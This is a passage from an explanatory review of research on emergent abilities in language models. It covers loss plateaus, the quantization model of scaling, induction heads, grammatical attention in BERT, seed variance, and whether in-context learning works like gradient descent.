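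These experiments give unusually direct evidence about what causes a plateau, though in a very small model. Gopalani and Hu don't know why attention is slow to learn. One possible reason, based on the two-weight model, is that an attention score depends on the product of two learned matrices, one producing "queries" and the other "keys", and neither receives much gradient until the other is useful.

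Some of the same symptoms appear in real language models. In four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between internal vectors rose above 0.9 within a few training steps, and many answers repeated a single token. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the similarity was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. So large models go through a comparable phase, but they leave it very early. These measurements don't explain an ability like arithmetic, which might appear tens of thousands of steps later.

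The theory is less developed. Gopalani and Hu point out that proofs of saddle-to-saddle dynamics in transformers assume starting weights that shrink towards zero and diagonal attention, which leaves out most of the attention parameters. In the two-weight model, starting the product at 0.1 instead of 0.0001 moves the halfway point to time 1.1 and nearly removes the plateau. The networks in the parity and attention experiments stalled without vanishingly small starting weights, so tiny weights cannot be the only cause of plateaus, and the proofs for those cases are still partial.

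### Many sudden drops in one smooth curve

If language models learn in sudden drops, it seems odd that their overall loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the smooth curve is a sum of many small drops. They assume that a model's knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given unit or lacks it. A unit might be a fact or a procedure such as continuing a numbered list. Models learn the most frequently useful ones first, and the $k$-th most useful one helps with a fraction of predictions

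$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

for some positive $\alpha$. Suppose each unit lowers the loss from $b$ to $a$ on the predictions that use it. A model with the first $n$ units then has an average loss of

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; a + C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

with $C$ a constant. This is a power law, the same smooth shape that researchers observe in language models. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the hundredth unit is useful about 630 times less often than the first, so learning it lowers the average loss by a 630th as much. Its arrival could be completely abrupt and still not show in the average.

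To turn this into a prediction about parameters, Michaud and colleagues assume that every unit takes up the same amount of a network's capacity, so $n$ is proportional to the number of parameters. They also assume that the number of training steps needed to learn a unit is proportional to $1/p_k$. If a pattern's strength is proportional to how often it occurs, the two-weight model gives nearly the same rule, since its waiting time is about $\ln(s/u_0)/2s$. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025) describes a 2024 model by Nam and colleagues that makes this connection explicitly, with an S-curve for each skill.

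Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on 500 sparse-parity tasks at once, each depending on three of 100 bits. Extra input bits identified the task, and some tasks were far more common than others, with $\alpha = 0.4$. The loss on each task stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different tasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. The same happened across networks of different widths. Each task had an approximate network size below which networks failed to learn it and above which they succeeded. This pattern fits the 2022 definition of emergence, even though it isn't visible in the loss averaged over all tasks.

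Those tasks were discrete by design, so they don't show whether language is discrete too. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of text. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular model size. For most, it fell at several sizes, which they interpret as many units contributing to one prediction.

This interpretation makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because an abrupt curve counts as one unit and a gradual curve as many. The paper acknowledges this and says it might be simpler to treat the whole process as smooth. It also uses only one training run per model size, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

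They also tried to find the units directly, grouping 10,000 correctly predicted tokens by how similar their gradients were. Many groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The two agree within their stated uncertainty of 0.2 or more, but a wide range of other slopes would have agreed too.

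Splitting up the loss during training may give better evidence. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that Kangaslahti and colleagues tracked the loss separately for groups of examples in language models and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. This supports the claim that smooth curves conceal sudden changes, but does not establish that models learn everything in units.

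*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model predicts fairly well how loss falls as parameters increase, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls over training steps. An alternative "Domino" model, in which the number of learned skills grows in proportion to training time, seems to fit published results better, though it fails in other cases. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the original idea to argue that the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available, because repeating the same text adds no new rare skills.

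### From training time to model size

Most of these results follow a single network during training, whereas the 2022 definition compares finished models of different sizes. The two are linked because, as Rawal and DeWeese observe, a finished model lacks whatever it had not learned when training stopped. Michaud and colleagues note that larger networks learn more from the same amount of data, which would make their drops come earlier in training.

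In the two-weight example, a model that trains until time 5 reaches 69% of the target, while one that learns 70% as fast reaches only 10% in the same time. A modest, constant difference in learning speed can therefore make it look as if one model has an ability and the other lacks it. All sizes of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text, so the smaller models may have stopped training before their loss on three-digit sums dropped.

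Nobody has shown that this is what happened, but the explanation predicts that a smaller model would gain the ability with more training, provided it has the capacity. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 fits that prediction. It was trained on far more text than GPT-3 and adds numbers almost perfectly, though the two models also differ in other ways.

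## The order in which skills form during pre-training

Before training, a language model gives every token roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, its loss is then about 11.1. The easiest way to lower it is to learn how common each token is. If commas make up 4% of the text, a model that always gives commas a probability of 4% has a loss of 3.2 on commas, without using the preceding text. Learning which token tends to follow which is the next easiest, since it requires only the current token. A 2022 study by Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen, cited in *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026), found that language models predicted first from token frequencies, then approximately from word pairs, and only later from more of the context.

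The later steps require attention layers. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, a network with none can learn only word pairs. With one attention layer, it can also learn that C tends to follow B when A occurred somewhere earlier. With two, it can form induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

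### An induction head at work on four tokens

At each position, an attention head compares a query with the keys of all the positions so far and collects information from those that match best. Suppose the text is A B C A, where the letters stand for any tokens, and the model has to predict what comes next. A head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, looks one position back and adds what it finds:

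| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing |
| 2 | B | "A came before" |
| 3 | C | "B came before" |
| 4 | A | "C came before" |

At position 4, the induction head in a later layer searches for a position marked "A came before". Only position 2 matches, so the head attends to it and copies the token there, B, which raises B's score. The model therefore predicts B, the token that followed A the first time.

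This works even for tokens that never occurred together in training, because the circuit is a procedure and doesn't depend on a stored list of pairs. The circuit normally needs two layers, since a key in the first layer reflects only the token at its own position and not the one before it. As with the two weights that multiply, neither head is likely to lower the loss much without the other.

### The change in 34 models

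*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked induction heads to the abrupt change in 34 models, each trained once, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The paper measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 before the change and about 0.4 after it. This means the models gave the right token at most 16% more probability at the later position before the change, and about 49% more after it. The difference then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes.

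The researchers also scored every head on repeated sequences of random tokens and found that induction heads formed in the same period. This was between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the large models, or about 1–2% of the way through training, and between 1 and 3 billion tokens in the small ones.

Most sudden gains don't show up in the average loss, but this one makes a visible bump in it, presumably because text often repeats itself. The models' new mistakes also suggest copying. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, predictions improved for the last part of "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred, but got worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

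To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key includes part of the previous token's key:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. This change lets a single head do the work of both. With it, one-layer models went through the transition, which they normally never do, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In another test, removing the induction heads from small trained attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

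The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from these models, and they had only about 15 checkpoints per model, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. They also suggest that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, and that induction heads might be just one of the results. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that copied random sequences and also did more abstract work. One attended to the matching word when the model translated between English, French and German. These findings make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but there are only a few examples.

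### Why the change is abrupt

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied how these heads form in small two-layer transformers. Each prompt contained two labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image of the same character as one of them. The labels were random each time, so the model had to copy the answer from the prompt. It soon learned to choose between the two labels in the prompt, which gave 50% accuracy instead of the 20% expected from guessing among all five labels. Accuracy stayed at that level for a while, then quickly rose to 99.99%.

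Several heads in the second layer became induction heads, and their effects added up. The strongest head could solve about 98% of the problems alone, and so could the others together without it. When the researchers trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on, it still learned the task, but later. The extra heads therefore speed up learning but aren't needed for the finished skill, which may be one reason larger models gain skills sooner.

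Adding up many heads that each change gradually can't explain the jump, because the sum can't rise more steeply, relative to its total height, than the steepest of the individual curves. Singh and colleagues suggest that the jump comes from parts of the circuit interacting. They held selected activations fixed throughout training and identified three parts that each develop smoothly. One is the step that copies the label to the output, which researchers had often assumed was easy. If the circuit needs all three parts, their strengths roughly multiply. With each part at half strength, the circuit has an eighth of its full effect, and with each at 80%, it has about half.

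### Grammar and the attention that comes before it

As with induction heads, grammatical skill in BERT came with a change in attention. BERT is an older type of language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it with three random seeds, and each time the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. As this drop began, certain attention heads started to focus on grammatically related words, such as a noun's verb or adjective. Soon afterwards, the models improved abruptly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each pair. The jumps also appeared under continuous metrics.

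To find out whether the attention caused the improvement, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma(x_i,x_j)$$

The sum covers pairs of grammatically related words, and $\gamma$ is the largest attention weight between them. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

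| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Under a permanent penalty, the model's grammar never improved abruptly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention structure is necessary for complex grammar. That may be a little strong, since the penalised model still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. The penalty also makes it harder for the model to use the most informative words, which could hurt its grammar regardless of the order in which skills usually form. Rewarding the attention structure did not raise the BLiMP score, so strengthening it is not enough to improve grammar.

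The temporary penalties avoid some of these problems, because the models later trained without restriction. A short penalty slightly lowered the loss, although this advantage faded with longer training. But at around 6,000 steps, the penalised models adopted a different strategy. If the penalty lasted beyond that point, the spike in grammatical attention never appeared, even after the researchers removed the penalty. So the skills a model learns early can affect which ones it learns later.

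### Dating skills in fifty training runs

It is hard to tell from one or a few training runs whether a skill always appears at the same time. Vatsal Baherwani and colleagues addressed this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), using Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They used ten training runs for each size, each with a different random seed and 154 checkpoints.

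They tested four skills with one prompt each: finishing the repetition of a string of numbers, completing a word that had occurred earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in a sentence about two people. A skill counted as learned if greedy decoding gave the right token at the end of training. The researchers then used binary search to find the first checkpoint that also gave it, which they could do because they had found that models did not lose these skills after learning them.

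All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to repeat the string, but some smaller models never did. Most runs at about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, failed to choose the right name. Runs of the same size learned skills at widely different points in training, but larger models generally learned each skill earlier. This supports the suggested link between training time and model size.

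Greedy decoding did not create the jumps, because the probability of the right token also rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. However, most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the model trains on about 2 billion tokens in that time, so a change that looks instant could be spread over many steps. The same skill also appeared at different points in training depending on the prompt, so a test with many prompts would show a more gradual rise.

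To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it. An attention head's output is $SV$, where $S$ is its attention pattern and $V$ is the information at each position. They ran the earlier checkpoint with one head's $S$ replaced by the pattern from the later checkpoint, leaving $V$ and the rest of the model unchanged. They repeated this for each head and selected the 16 whose replacement raised the probability of the right token most. Replacing all 16 patterns together recovered most of the difference between the checkpoints, so the earlier model now had the skill. Replacing fewer patterns had a smaller effect.

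This is strong evidence that the earlier model already had most of what it needed and mainly lacked the right attention. However, the experiment made the skill appear only one checkpoint earlier, and the researchers chose the heads using the same prompt on which they measured the effect. They did check whether other prompts for repeating a string depended on the same heads. In the 410-million-parameter model, two prompts shared about 6 of their 16 heads on average, compared with the one or two expected by chance. In one run, though, the overlap was barely above chance.

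The point in training at which a skill shows up in a model's answers also depends on the output matrix, which turns the internal state into token scores and which the model also has to learn. He and colleagues found a case in which this matrix lagged behind the internal state. By step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the internal state of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between the singular and plural verb forms was still at chance.

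When He and colleagues increased the learning rate of only the output matrix in a 31-million-parameter model, a similar gap closed sooner and the final loss hardly changed. This problem mainly affects dates early in training. Pythia's output matrix reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, close to when Olsson's large models formed their induction heads.

### What makes an attention pattern hard to find

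Nobody knows exactly where a head should attend in ordinary text, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed two tasks in which the correct inputs to attend to are known. In the first, a one-layer transformer read 16 random bits and had to output 16 more, each the parity of three particular input bits. The model therefore had to solve 16 sparse-parity problems at once. The loss fell in steps, one each time the model learned which inputs determined one of the outputs. At one step that the researchers examined closely, the attention of two heads narrowed to the right inputs at the same moment.

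They then varied the number of input bits and how many of them mattered for each output. With 8 inputs, the model learned every version. With 16, it struggled most when about half of them mattered. With 32, it almost always failed within 10,000 steps, unless each output depended on a single input or on all of them. One reason may be the number of possible combinations of inputs. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits from 16 and about 600 million ways to choose 16 from 32, but only one way to choose them all.

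The second task had a simpler pattern but more text to search. The model read rows of coloured cells, in which a hidden rule determined each cell from three neighbouring cells in the row above. Longer rows made the plateau longer, and with 512 cells per row the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly didn't affect the plateau's length.

In both tasks, Baherwani and colleagues removed the plateau by adding a bonus to the attention scores of the right cells, much as Gopalani and Hu had done. With the bonus, the plateau in the second task lasted about 100 steps however long the rows were, so the rest of the computation was evidently easy to learn.

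More attention heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a pattern separately, so a model with more heads is more likely to find the right one. They did not test this directly, but it fits Singh and colleagues' finding that networks with more heads learned faster. Difficulty also depends on the architecture. MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with fixed learned weights between positions, learned the bit task about ten times as fast as the transformer but did worse on the coloured cells.

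Both tasks involve fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to search by content. Its formation also depends on context length. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time an induction head takes to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context makes it take about four times as long.

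### Random seeds and the chance of success

Zhao and colleagues studied how differences between runs affect a plot of ability against model size. They trained small transformers on two tasks, using 250 random seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition. They trained the addition networks on numbers of up to 35 digits, written in reverse with markers for each position, and then tested them on adding 40-digit numbers.

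At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one with high accuracy on the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. In most cases, the share of runs that got more than 20% right rose gradually with size, and so did the average accuracy of those runs. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trained one network per size could see either a jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random seeds.

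A smooth change in the probability of learning a skill can produce jumps in measured scores. Suppose that at five increasing sizes, a run has a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% chance of learning a skill, and that successful runs score 80% while the others score zero. The average score over many runs then rises in equal steps from 8% to 72%. Someone who trains one network at each size will see only scores of zero or 80%. There is a 57% chance that the results show a single jump, with every smaller model at zero and every larger one at 80%. The jump could come at any of four places, and in a second set of runs it would probably come at a different one.

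Size thresholds can still be real. For addition, Zhao and colleagues found that successful runs appeared suddenly once a network had three layers, or two heads per layer. Below that, every network failed on the longer numbers. But this minimum was much smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so a plot with one run per size would probably overestimate it. Chance can also make a larger model look worse. In the counting task, the average score fell and then rose as networks got wider because the share of successful runs temporarily dropped, although the successful networks kept improving.

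The two groups also persisted under a continuous score, which was the loss on each answer's worst token, averaged over all answers:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\,\max_i\; L(x_i)$$

where $X$ is the set of test problems and $L(x_i)$ is the loss on token $i$ of an answer.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would take too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters instead. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with 80 random seeds in most conditions.

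When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at 25% or more, and above 20% all of them reached roughly the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently reached that level at 10%. The smaller models' losses on the answers also fell into separate groups, while their losses on the training text formed a single smooth distribution.

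However, 25% is no better than guessing, so the two groups differ mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format, a much simpler skill than knowing the subject. The models also shared most of their starting parameters, and fully independent runs could show a larger or smaller spread.

Zhao and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on English questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network that always moves the first auxiliary will begin with "Doesn't" instead. The training questions fitted both rules. Of 80 six-layer networks, most followed the correct rule on nearly every test sentence, while some followed the wrong one just as consistently. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% because they applied neither rule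 reliably.

A small Pythia model that never repeats the string may just have needed more training. That is unlikely for the addition networks, which Zhao and colleagues trained until they stopped improving on numbers of the lengths in their training data. They had apparently learned a method that worked only for those lengths, and more training might only have reinforced it.

### From small models to large ones

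The transition that Olsson and colleagues described occurs in models with up to 13 billion parameters, so at least one step in the order is not limited to small models. For their experiments on causes, Baherwani and colleagues used models of at most 410 million parameters and skills that can be shown in a single token. They leave open whether larger models learn more sophisticated skills the same way.

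Their results suggest that chance matters less for a given skill as models grow. At 160 million parameters and above, every run learned to repeat a string, and only the point in training when it did so varied. If harder skills follow the same pattern at larger sizes, seeds would matter most for skills that a model of a given size can only just learn, which are the ones people tend to call emergent. This remains a guess, because none of these groups trained several multi-billion-parameter models from scratch with different seeds. It is relevant to GPT-3's arithmetic, the best-known example of emergence, because OpenAI reported only one model of each size. A second 13-billion-parameter model might have scored well above or below the first one's 8.4% on three-digit addition, which would have changed the shape of the curve of accuracy against model size.

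## Learning from examples in the prompt as a result of gradient training

An induction head copies a pattern from earlier in the text, which is a simple kind of in-context learning. Few-shot prompting seems to require more than copying, since GPT-3 could unscramble words after a few solved examples. Researchers often connect this ability with gradient descent, but they make two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that gradient training produces in-context learning, because using earlier examples lowers the loss on ordinary text. The second is that in-context learning is itself a form of gradient descent, in which the model carries out something like a short training run on the solved examples while its parameters stay fixed.

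### A gradient step inside an attention layer

The idea of a training run inside the model sounds odd, but simple arithmetic shows how it could work. Suppose a prompt contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the output that goes with 3. A very simple learner predicts $wx$ for an input $x$ and adjusts the weight $w$ to reduce the squared error on the examples:

$$E(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2$$

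If $w$ starts at 0, the gradient is $-(1\times 2 + 2\times 4) = -10$. One gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 raises $w$ to 2, so the input 3 yields 6.

An attention layer can reach the same answer without storing a weight. Let the query be the new input, 3, let the keys be the example inputs, 1 and 2, and let the values be the example outputs, 2 and 4. Multiplying the query by each key gives attention scores of 3 and 6. The layer multiplies each value by its score and adds the results, which gives $3\times 2 + 6\times 4 = 30$. Scaling that by 0.2 gives 6 again. The answers agree for any examples, because both calculations add up the same products:

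$$\Big(\eta\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)\,x_q \;=\; \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x_q)$$

Here $x_q$ is the new input and $\eta$ is the step size. The left side is gradient descent starting from zero, and the right side is attention.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave the general construction, for inputs and outputs with many components. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the operation that turns an ordinary layer's scores into weights that add up to 1. This makes a difference. With the softmax, the layer in the example would output a weighted average of 2 and 4, about 3.9, and no average of those values can reach 6 unless another part of the network rescales it.

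More layers can take more gradient steps. Each layer subtracts the part its step accounts for from the example outputs, and the next layer works on the remainder. With a step size of 0.1, the first layer in the example would reach a weight of 1, leaving remainders of 1 and 2. The second layer would then add 0.5 to the weight.

The construction also assumes that each token holds both the input and the output of an example, whereas in text they come one after the other. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer model with inputs and outputs in separate tokens, its first layer apparently learned to merge neighbouring tokens, and its predictions then matched those of a single gradient step. Induction heads also depend on copying between neighbouring tokens.

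### What toy transformers learn to do

A construction proves only that suitable parameters exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and a new hidden rule. The layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best step size. On inputs larger than those in training, both got worse in the same way. After correcting for scale, the researchers could average the trained parameters with the constructed ones without losing accuracy.

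In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved that when inputs are drawn from a normal distribution, a linear attention layer with the lowest average error takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent. The size of this step can differ between directions, depending on how widely the inputs vary. They also cite a proof by Zhang and colleagues that gradient training reaches this optimum. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) contains a similar result for another distribution of inputs.

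The ideal layer still makes mistakes because its step size is a parameter, so it has to use the same value for every prompt. For two examples whose inputs are single numbers with variance 1, the formula from Ahn and colleagues gives a step size of 0.25 when applied to the squared error above. On the prompt with (1, 2) and (2, 4), the layer would therefore reach a weight of 2.5 and answer 7.5. The layer takes only one step of gradient descent, and a statistician would get a more accurate answer from the same two examples.

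The deeper models that von Oswald and colleagues trained, with two and five layers, beat the same number of ordinary gradient steps. They closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with the usual softmax and feed-forward layers and compared their predictions with those of several textbook methods. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, but the match was poor. Models with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, which fits the examples while penalising large weights. Models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares, which finds the best-fitting weights exactly.

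These comparisons are most informative when a prompt has fewer examples than the rule has unknown weights, because otherwise every good method finds the same rule. Akyürek and colleagues tested such ambiguous prompts, and the deep models consistently matched the least-squares solution with the smallest weights. When they added noise to the examples, the models behaved like ridge regression with the penalty that statistical theory recommends for that amount of noise.

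But gradient descent that starts from zero and runs for long enough also ends at the smallest-weight solution. So we can't tell from the models' answers whether their layers take many small steps or use some other procedure. Akyürek and colleagues also recovered the least-squares weights from the models' activations, most accurately in the later layers. These networks therefore appear to build a small model of the examples while reading them, whichever procedure they use.

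### The objection from pretrained models

All of these networks were trained only on regression prompts, specifically to learn from examples in context, whereas language models train on ordinary text. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that results about such networks reveal little about language models, because even if some transformer can carry out gradient descent, a pretrained one may not.

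They offer three kinds of evidence. The weakest concerns the parameters. In a model the size of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the real matrices are far denser. However, only certain products of the matrices matter, so a model could do the same calculation with quite different matrices.

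The order of the examples is better evidence. A gradient step on all the examples and the linear attention layer that imitates it both sum over the examples, so neither depends on their order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA the same eight examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities changed considerably. The change was larger than with fine-tuning methods that process examples one at a time, which are themselves somewhat sensitive to order. This rules out an exact equivalence, but a model could still do something like a gradient step alongside other calculations that depend on position.

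Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using four datasets, including news topics and film reviews, and up to eight examples. Prompting was usually more accurate. On news topics, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and took 512 to reach 69%. The ten most probable tokens also overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders.

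This is good evidence against the strong claim, which Shen and colleagues attribute to Dai and colleagues, that in-context learning amounts to fine-tuning the model itself. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the network trains a small internal model. The fine-tuning ran for 200 passes over a handful of examples, which encourages overfitting, while the proposed internal process takes about one step per layer. Shen and colleagues also tried training a single attention matrix in one layer and again found no match, but they could not test every part of the network that might serve as the internal model. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

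*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, calls the idea that each layer performs one gradient step a "still-debated hypothesis". *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) states the equivalence only for regression problems in the prompt. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes an extension to classification with ordinary softmax attention that replaces the plain product of two inputs with a measure of similarity. A more direct test would be to find the internal weights in a large pretrained model, change them, and check whether its answers change as the theory predicts.

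### Which data make in-context learning worthwhile

The claim that gradient training produces in-context learning has stronger support, because researchers can change the training data and see whether the ability still appears. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one more image to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorising labels or, when the character had already appeared in the sequence, by copying its label from there.

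To find out which it had learned, the researchers tested it on unfamiliar characters with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, which made memorised labels useless. Several properties of the training data made networks better at this test:

- Burstiness, meaning that the character to be labelled had already appeared several times in the same sequence.
- A large number of different characters. Performance improved as the number rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800.
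- Changing labels, so that a character could have one label in one sequence and another elsewhere.
- Variation between images of the same character.

All of these properties except burstiness make memorising harder, and burstiness makes copying more useful. Every bursty sequence helps a network learn to copy, but it can learn a character's label only when that character appears. With 12,800 characters instead of 1,600, each appears an eighth as often. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on more characters memorised more slowly even after the same number of exposures to each one. Perhaps copying had already removed most of the loss, leaving only a weak gradient for memorising.

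Ordinary text has similar properties. A surname may be rare in general but occur twenty times in one article, and many words change their meaning with context. Word frequencies also follow Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, where $r$ is its rank and $\alpha$ is close to 1. When Chan and colleagues gave their characters this distribution, networks memorised the common ones and still learned unfamiliar ones from context. The networks learned only from context when all characters were equally common, and mostly memorised when the distribution was much steeper.

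The architecture also matters. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a summary forward, never did better than chance on the unfamiliar characters, even with the same data and number of parameters. The effects of the data don't depend on using a conventional computer. *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026) describes an electronic circuit that can learn either strategy, and more classes, more burstiness and more noise favour in-context learning in it too.

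These tasks use images or artificial symbols, so they don't show how much each property of real text contributes to in-context learning. But they show that ordinary gradient descent on prediction errors is enough to produce this ability, without a special training objective, when it helps predict the training data.

### How the ability can fade

The ability to learn from examples in the prompt can fade with more training. Chan and colleagues stopped after 500,000 steps, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Accuracy on the unfamiliar characters rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. The decline also occurred in deeper networks and when the researchers replaced the images with the vectors that LLaMA uses to represent tokens.

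A network can lose an ability even as its loss falls. Every training sequence contained another example of the character to be labelled, so the networks could have simply copied its label, but they moved away from copying. The researchers suspected that attention never matches two different images of a character perfectly, which leaves a small error that memorised labels can remove.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, supports this. They found that a small two-layer network ended up using memory to choose among the labels in the prompt, rather than relying on memory alone. Suppose that in training, character X always has label 24 and Y has label 25, and a test prompt swaps them. Early in training, the network follows the prompt and labels X as 25. Later, it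 answers 24, the label it memorized.

The second layer hardly changed during this switch and went on copying a label from the prompt to the output. The first layer's heads, however, stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. Singh and colleagues confirmed that the change was in the first layer by putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network. Versions from after the initial learning behaved much as they had before the swap.

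The later strategy also helped the earlier one to form. When the researchers trained a network on data that only in-context learning could solve, its loss plateaued for a long time, but it learned quickly when they gave it the finished second layer from a normal run. As with other multi-part circuits, having one part in place made the other much easier to learn.

Finally, they made the image in the prompt identical to the one the network had to label, so that attention could match them exactly. In-context learning then persisted. L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss, was another remedy in the 2023 experiments. A moderate penalty seemed to prevent the decline completely, but the decline returned when the penalty was too strong. Copying uses one procedure for all characters and apparently needs smaller parameters than memorising thousands of labels.

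*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more general explanation. When a model trains on a finite set of tasks, the simplest part of the memorising solution is close to the general solution, so the model generalises for a time before it memorises. On this view, the temporary ability to generalise is a kind of underfitting.

It is unclear whether anything similar happens in large language models. Singh and colleagues did not test any, but they suggest that the many rare words in natural language may delay the decline. Shen and colleagues studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, and found that its few-shot accuracy on news topics stayed about the same over a stretch of training in which its parameters kept changing.

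### Do other emergent abilities reduce to in-context learning?

If gradient training explains in-context learning, and in-context learning explains the abilities that people call emergent, then little is left to explain. *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) argues for the second claim. It notes that most reports of emergence used prompts with solved examples. A large model might do well on such a test because it is good at learning from examples in general, not because it has acquired the ability being tested.

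To separate emergent abilities from in-context learning, Lu and colleagues removed the examples from the prompts. Instruction tuning, which is post-training to follow written requests, might still let a model draw on in-context learning without examples, so the critical tests were those of base models given no examples. In more than 1,000 experiments, covering 22 tasks and four model families, almost no emergent ability remained under these conditions. Two tasks were exceptions, and Lu and colleagues attribute what in-context learning does not explain to memory and knowledge of language.

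This control, which removes the solved examples, can hide an ability that the model has. A base model continues text, and the text after a bare question could be an answer or another question. Solved examples show the model which task to do and what form the answer should take. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the ability or the prompt didn't elicit it.

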